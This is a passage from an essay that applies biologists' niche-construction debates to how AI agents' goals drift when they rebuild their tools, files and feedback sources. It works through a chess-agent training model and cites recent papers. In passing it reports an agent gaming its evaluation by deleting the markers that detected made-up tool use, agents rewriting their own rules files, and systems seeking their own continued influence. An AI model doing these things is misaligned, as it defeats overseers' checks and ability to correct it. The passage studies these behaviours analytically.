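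Even perfectly faithful agents would therefore have lost most of their original principles, unless the rewriting happened to restore them. Finding out what the agents' own revisions contribute would require running the simulation without the imposed rewriting or the replacement of farms. If farms still returned less and less beer, the agents' revisions would be the likely cause.

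## Applying the biologists' argument to an agent's goals

An agent that leaves notes for its next session and tools for its next task looks much like a beaver building a dam. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) calls recent AI systems niche constructors and gives three examples. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, changes codebases it will later work in. OpenClaw agents install skills on robots, which then offer the agents new abilities. And AI agents made 110 improvements in 12 hours to Andrej Karpathy's software for training small language models, which may be used to produce later agents.

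The case depends on these examples, but Baciak and colleagues don't test whether the altered code or robots changed what later agents aimed at, or which agents people kept using. Niche construction has to alter selection on some organism under the narrower definition that Laland and colleagues adopted, and a tidier codebase may only make the next task easier. It is also unclear what is supposed to be evolving, since elsewhere in the paper the "organisms" are AI companies that compete for money, computing power and talent.

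Baciak and colleagues also distinguish systems that modify their operating environments from systems that modify their own "architectures and objectives", and they think AI has not yet reached the second stage. But that distinction is reassuring only if an agent can rebuild its environment without altering its objectives, which is the point in question.

*Substrate-Agnostic 3x* (2026) argues that altered surroundings count as an inheritance because of the information in them, whatever their makers are made of. If so, niche construction isn't limited to living things, and a folder of notes could be an ecological inheritance just as a burrow is. But the folder has no effect on later agents if none of them opens it, so an inheritance can exist without putting the heir's goals at risk.

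### Matching the parts

None of these writers compares the biologists' theory with an agent's goals part by part. The comparison below is an inference from the two literatures, and people in either field might reject it.

| In a population of organisms | In an agent |
|---|---|
| Gene frequencies | Goals, and the weight of each |
| Natural selection | Whatever process updates the goals, such as training |
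| Constructed surroundings | Rebuilt tools and infrastructure |
| Ecological inheritance | Files and tools that later sessions find |

Suppose that the chess agent mainly wants to win but also wants, for its own sake, to win quickly, and that *g* is the weight it gives to speed. Every night, a training program moves *g* part of the way towards *s*, the weight that would best fit the games in the archive:

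*g*′ = *g* + *c*(*s* − *g*)

Here *c* is the strength of the update channel. If *g* is 0.10, *s* is 0.30 and *c* is 0.1, then *g* is 0.12 the next morning.

### The sceptics' argument

The sceptics in biology hold that a dam affects evolution only by altering what selection favours. The equivalent claim about agents is that surroundings change an agent's goals only through an update channel. On this view, rebuilding a room can cause goal change, as a bug or a power surge can, but it is not a separate kind of goal change. In the equation, pruning the archive has no effect on *g* if *c* is zero.

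A simulation in *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (2026) might illustrate a missing channel. In ten runs of 50,000 generations each, agents used energy to release a chemical into their neighbourhood. In ten sham runs they used the same energy, but the program released nothing. The chemical reached an average level of 0.48 in the real runs and zero in the sham ones, yet the complexity of the agents' behaviour was 0.068 in both. The paper concludes that the agents' policies did not respond to the chemical. This conclusion goes a little beyond the measurement, because two different policies can be equally complex. Still, the chess agent could use the same design to compare a real refit with a sham one that took as long and used as much electricity but left the room unchanged.

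When applied to agents, the sceptics' argument follows almost directly from the definition of an update channel. It is still useful because an agent that accepts it can look for these channels instead of worrying about its surroundings in general. The argument doesn't show that changes outside the agent are safer than changes inside it, just as the biological sceptics never claimed that dams have small effects.

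### The advocates' argument

Advocates of niche construction reply that organisms change their surroundings in a consistent direction and that the changes add up, so anyone who treats the surroundings as background will miss what drives evolution. Suppose the chess agent deletes long games every day because they take up more disk space. As a result, *s* is always 0.2 above the current value of *g*. Compare this with an archive that nobody touches, where *s* stays at 0.30:

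| Nights of training | *g* with an untouched archive | *g* with daily deletions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 0.29 | 0.70 |

An engineer who measured the archive on the first day and treated it as fixed would predict a weight on speed of 0.29 after a month. The actual weight would be 0.70, so the agent would care more about speed than about winning. A sceptic could correctly reply, as the biologists did about milk, that the same update rule produced both columns. But an agent deciding whether to start deleting games needs the figures in the right-hand column, and it can only work them out by including its own later deletions in the forecast.

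The agent directs its deletions at saving disk space, and the change in its goal is a side effect. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) found in simulations that a steady drift can even begin by chance (*Dynamics of niche construction in adaptable populations evolving in diverse environments*). The simulated individuals lived in a row of 100 niches. Each inherited a "preferred" state of the environment, meaning only the state in which it was fittest, and a tendency to raise or lower the state of any niche it bred in. Half of each generation's alterations carried over to the next.

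When the whole population competed together, it built at random at first, then happened to lean slightly in one direction. Individuals whose preferred state lay further in that direction did better, which let the population spread into the next niche and build the same way there. In nine of ten trials, the population ended up at either end of the row, while populations that could not build stayed near the middle. The individuals' building determined where the population's preferences went, even though no individual aimed for the end of the row or changed its own preferred state.

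### The conditional argument

Under Edelaar and colleagues' compromise, a deeper burrow is itself a case of evolution if offspring inherit it, but it is only a cause of selection on the animals' fur. By the same reasoning, a change to an agent's surroundings counts as a goal change when the altered thing itself carries the goal forward to the agent's later self. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly counts as memory only the records that "preserve continuity", such as the state of a task or lessons from earlier tasks, and leaves out other files an agent may produce.

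One way to apply this is to restore the old version of whatever was changed and see whether the old goal returns without retraining. An instruction file passes this test if the agent reads its goal from the file at startup. The archive fails because, once the training program has moved *g* to 0.70, restoring the deleted games does not by itself bring *g* back to 0.10, though more training on them might.

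An agent can check a new instruction file in advance by comparing it with its present goal, much as it would check an edit to its own code. It can't read its future goal in an archive of games, so it has to forecast what goal training on them will produce. A sceptic would say that reading a file is just a very short update channel. We can predict the agent's behaviour equally well with either description, but the distinction matters when the agent has to check a change in advance.

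### Fans, files and feedback

Suppose the agent installs a new cooling system. Fans don't carry a goal, so the conditional argument gives no reason for concern. The sceptics' argument gives the agent reason to ask whether heat or cold can reach anything that updates its goals. Usually they can't, but suppose better cooling lets the training program run twice a night instead of once. Training then closes 19 percent of the gap between *g* and *s* each night instead of 10 percent. With the daily deletions, *g* reaches 0.48 after ten nights instead of 0.30. The fans have nearly doubled the speed of an existing channel. The agent could catch this by asking what runs on the cooled machines, and if no training runs there, it can approve the fans.

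Edits to an instruction file range from trivial to drastic. If the file tells the agent to win and to finish each game within an hour, changing the limit to two hours alters a means, but deleting the instruction to win alters the end. It also matters who writes the file. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, describes two agents, Cline and Gemini CLI, whose language models write instructions that persist between sessions. A third agent, OpenHands, reads such files but never writes them.

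The advocates' argument applies most strongly to agents that, like Cline, can edit their own rules file. An agent that keeps running out of time in one session might add the line "speed matters most". In the next session, it might treat that line as a goal and add more rules to serve it. Each edit would look reasonable under the rules in force at the time, so someone checking each edit against the latest version of the file would miss the drift, but would catch it by checking against the original. An agent that only reads its file can't start this process, though it still depends on whoever can edit the file.

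In the third change, the agent adds a new source of feedback, for example by connecting its training program to a website where spectators rate each game for excitement. The connection does not immediately change anything that holds the goal, so by the conditional argument it is not a goal change, although it may do more damage than any edit to the file. If the website counts as a carrier of the agent's *future* goal, then so does anything else that will affect the goal, and the conditional argument becomes the sceptics' argument. On the sceptics' argument, the new source is an update channel by design and needs the most scrutiny of the three changes.

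*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models what happens when the feedback is wrong. Agents choose between two actions, and the best policy is to choose the first with a probability that depends on the world. Suppose most agents choose it 40 percent of the time when 60 would be best. They try variants of themselves, and an evaluator keeps the variant closest to its own target. If that target is mistakenly 50 percent, the agents settle at 50. Trying more variants gets them to 50 sooner but not past it, and by the evaluator's measure they improve until they get there.

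A few agents that already choose the first action 60 percent of the time can eventually correct this by leaving more copies. By the model's growth formula, their numbers rise by about 2 percent per generation relative to the agents at 50 percent. If they begin as one agent in 10,000, they need about 460 generations to become half the population. They would have needed only about 114 if the others had stayed at 40 percent. By improving the other agents a little, the mistaken feedback makes their remaining error much slower to remove. A single chess agent that adopts a bad source of feedback has no rivals to replace it, unless somebody kept an earlier copy.

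An agent may also damage a source of feedback it already has. Lo and Zhao cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-modifying coding system in which one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the evaluation used to detect made-up tool use.

The three arguments are therefore useful at different points in a decision. The agent can use the sceptics' argument to find the changes that need checking, and the conditional argument to tell whether it can check a change by reading it or has to forecast its effects. The advocates' argument gives the agent a reason to forecast months of its own behaviour, not just the first night.

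### The same tastes at new prices

All of this assumes that we can tell a changed goal from an old goal pursued in new conditions. The economists Stigler and Becker argued in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) that we should nearly always assume the goal is unchanged. They proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explaining changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes.

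Their best-known example is music. The more good music people hear, the more they tend to want. Stigler and Becker explain this without a change of taste by supposing that people want *appreciation*, which they produce from listening time and skill. If an hour of listening gives a beginner one unit of appreciation and an experienced listener two, practice cuts the time needed for a unit from an hour to half an hour. The listener then produces more appreciation, though her taste for it hasn't changed. Stigler and Becker call the accumulated skill consumption capital.

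Heroin works the other way, because past use reduces the euphoria that each dose produces. A user might begin with two doses that give five units each. Later, when a dose gives only two units, he settles for eight units, which takes four doses. He now uses twice as much heroin for less euphoria, though what he wants hasn't changed. Stigler and Becker explain advertising similarly. If it persuades a buyer, rightly or wrongly, that a $100 bracelet will bring her 12.5 units of prestige instead of 10, the price of prestige falls from $10 to $8 a unit. They also argue that older people keep to their customs when the world changes because they have invested in skills that suit the former conditions and have fewer years left to benefit from learning new ones.

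Much of what looks like goal change in an agent may be of this kind. A chess agent with an archive full of gambits plays more gambits because it has become good at them, and it may want to win as much as before. An agent that keeps using an old tool after a refit may be like an older person who relies on old skills. In such cases, the rebuilt surroundings have changed how hard it is to reach the goal by different means, without changing the goal.

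But Stigler and Becker don't claim to have shown that tastes never change. They say their thesis can't be proved directly, and that economists should choose between it and its rival by which gives more useful results. They also admit that anyone can quickly think of behaviour it doesn't yet explain. Another problem is that almost any behaviour will fit some fixed taste if the explanation can appeal to any skill, belief or hidden price. Even an agent whose instruction file has been rewritten still has its old taste for obeying the file, but that wouldn't reassure an agent that wanted to win.

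Philosophers have since asked what the thesis leaves out. According to Dietrich and List (2011), standard models of rational choice allow no genuine preference change, because they assume fixed preferences over fully described outcomes. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* compares three alternatives. In the first, preferences change only when the agent learns something. In the second, its prior beliefs can change too. In the third, its fundamental desires can change. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, believe that fundamental desires do change. They doubt that new information explains every case like that of a child who wants to be a firefighter but grows up to prefer tax accountancy.

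This is hard to settle for people but sometimes easy for a machine, because an engineer can look at the stored utility function and see that it now assigns 1 to everything. Where no such function exists, researchers can offer the agent an easy way to pursue its old goal, as they might to rule out a mistake. By Stigler and Becker's reasoning, an agent that still has its old tastes should accept the offer, because the old goal is easy to pursue again.

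### Where the comparison fails

Unlike a beaver, an agent may foresee some of the effects of changing its surroundings. If the chess agent foresaw that its deletions would raise *g* to 0.70, it could save the same disk space by deleting games at random, which would leave *s* roughly where it was. So the advocates' argument describes a default drift that an agent with enough foresight can avoid. Language-model agents have not shown much of this foresight so far. For example, the customer-service agent that began granting refunds after one high rating gave no sign of having foreseen the change.

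Beavers also don't want fitness, and populations don't want to keep their gene frequencies. When an allele rises from half of all copies to three-fifths, nothing has gone wrong. Biology therefore has no counterpart to goal stability. The biologists' theory can help an agent predict which changes will follow from a refit, but any reason to resist those changes has to come from the agent's present goals.

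A trained AI system may be a partial exception. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats training as selection among "cognitive patterns", the computations inside a system that influence its actions. If a robot earns reward for picking up trash, training strengthens whatever pattern made it reach for the trash. Most such patterns need not aim at reward, just as beavers need not aim at fitness. But some systems, which the post calls fitness-seekers, might come to pursue reward or their own continued influence for its own sake. A fitness-seeker that learned of a new source of feedback could change its behaviour immediately, without retraining or any change in what it ultimately wants. A later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the model leaves out the effects of reflection and deliberation. That is a serious gap here,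 because an agent that wants to keep its goals would do so by reflecting on them.

Finally, selection needs a population, while a single agent can learn. Lo and Zhao compare the speed of the two in a model where one agent in 10,000 already behaves in the best way for a changed world. They count the generations until the population has eliminated 99 percent of its disadvantage. Selection alone takes about 145 generations. If the other agents also learn, closing a tenth of the gap each generation and passing on the result, it takes 22. If they also try one variant of themselves per generation, it takes about six. If no agent has the right behaviour at the start, the population never acquires it through selection alone, because the model has no mutation, but it still does through learning.

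The Price equation, which Edelaar and colleagues used, divides change into a part due to selection and a part due to differences between parent and offspring. With only one agent and one successor, there are no variants to select among, so the first part is zero. If *g* goes from 0.10 to 0.12 overnight, the whole 0.02 comes from the second part. The sceptics' claim that only selection and a few similar processes produce evolution is therefore weak for a single agent, though their point about channels still holds. The conditional argument is the least weakened of the three, because it depended on the second part from the start.

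### When there are many agents

However, developers run thousands of copies of most AI agents, and they and their users drop the ones that do badly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes this replacement as a selection pressure that could become more important, in addition to the existing pressure from training. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) adds that systems whose behaviour helps them get copied can become more common without intending to. People can counter this by restoring or supplying the systems whose behaviour they favour. In that paper's model, though, selection favours no alignment at all if this help too often reaches the wrong systems.

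*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows how what is best for one copy can differ from what is best for the whole line of copies. In each generation, the environment rewards either finishing the task or following a rule of conduct, and it rewards the same thing for every copy. Copies that did the other thing leave no successors. Suppose the environment rewards the task 80 percent of the time. A copy that always does the task then has the best chance of leaving successors, 80 percent. But if every copy does the task, the whole line dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct.

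Suppose that each rewarded copy leaves two successors and that 80 percent of copies do the task while 20 percent observe the rule. The line grows by a factor of 1.6 when the environment rewards the task and shrinks to 0.4 of its size when it rewards conduct. Over five typical generations, four that reward the task and one that rewards conduct, it grows by a factor of 1.6⁴ × 0.4, or about 2.6. Brennan and colleagues prove that no other fixed division does better in the long run. An individual copy that follows this mixture does what the environment rewards only 68 percent of the time.

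If the agents rebuild their surroundings so that only the task earns a reward, the copies that follow the rule will die out, even if every copy keeps its own goal perfectly. The sceptics' and advocates' arguments about beavers apply here in much the same way. Chassang's simulated farms had both problems at once, because their written principles changed while selection replaced the farms that held them.

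Selection can also act on what agents leave behind. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers a memory store that every running copy can read and edit. The notes that survive there are the ones that lead agents to keep or repeat them, whether or not they serve anyone's goal. Shared surroundings can also become unstable. When all of Nisioti and Moulin-Frier's simulated individuals lived in a single niche and altered it together, the population died out in all ten trials. With 20 niches it died out in four, and with 100 in two. The instability that caused these extinctions had nothing to do with goals, but it is a reason not to let every copy of an agent alter the same workspace.

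An agent in a population like this could find and close every channel through which it is updated, and its goal could still disappear from the population because the tools and tests it helped build favoured copies with different goals.
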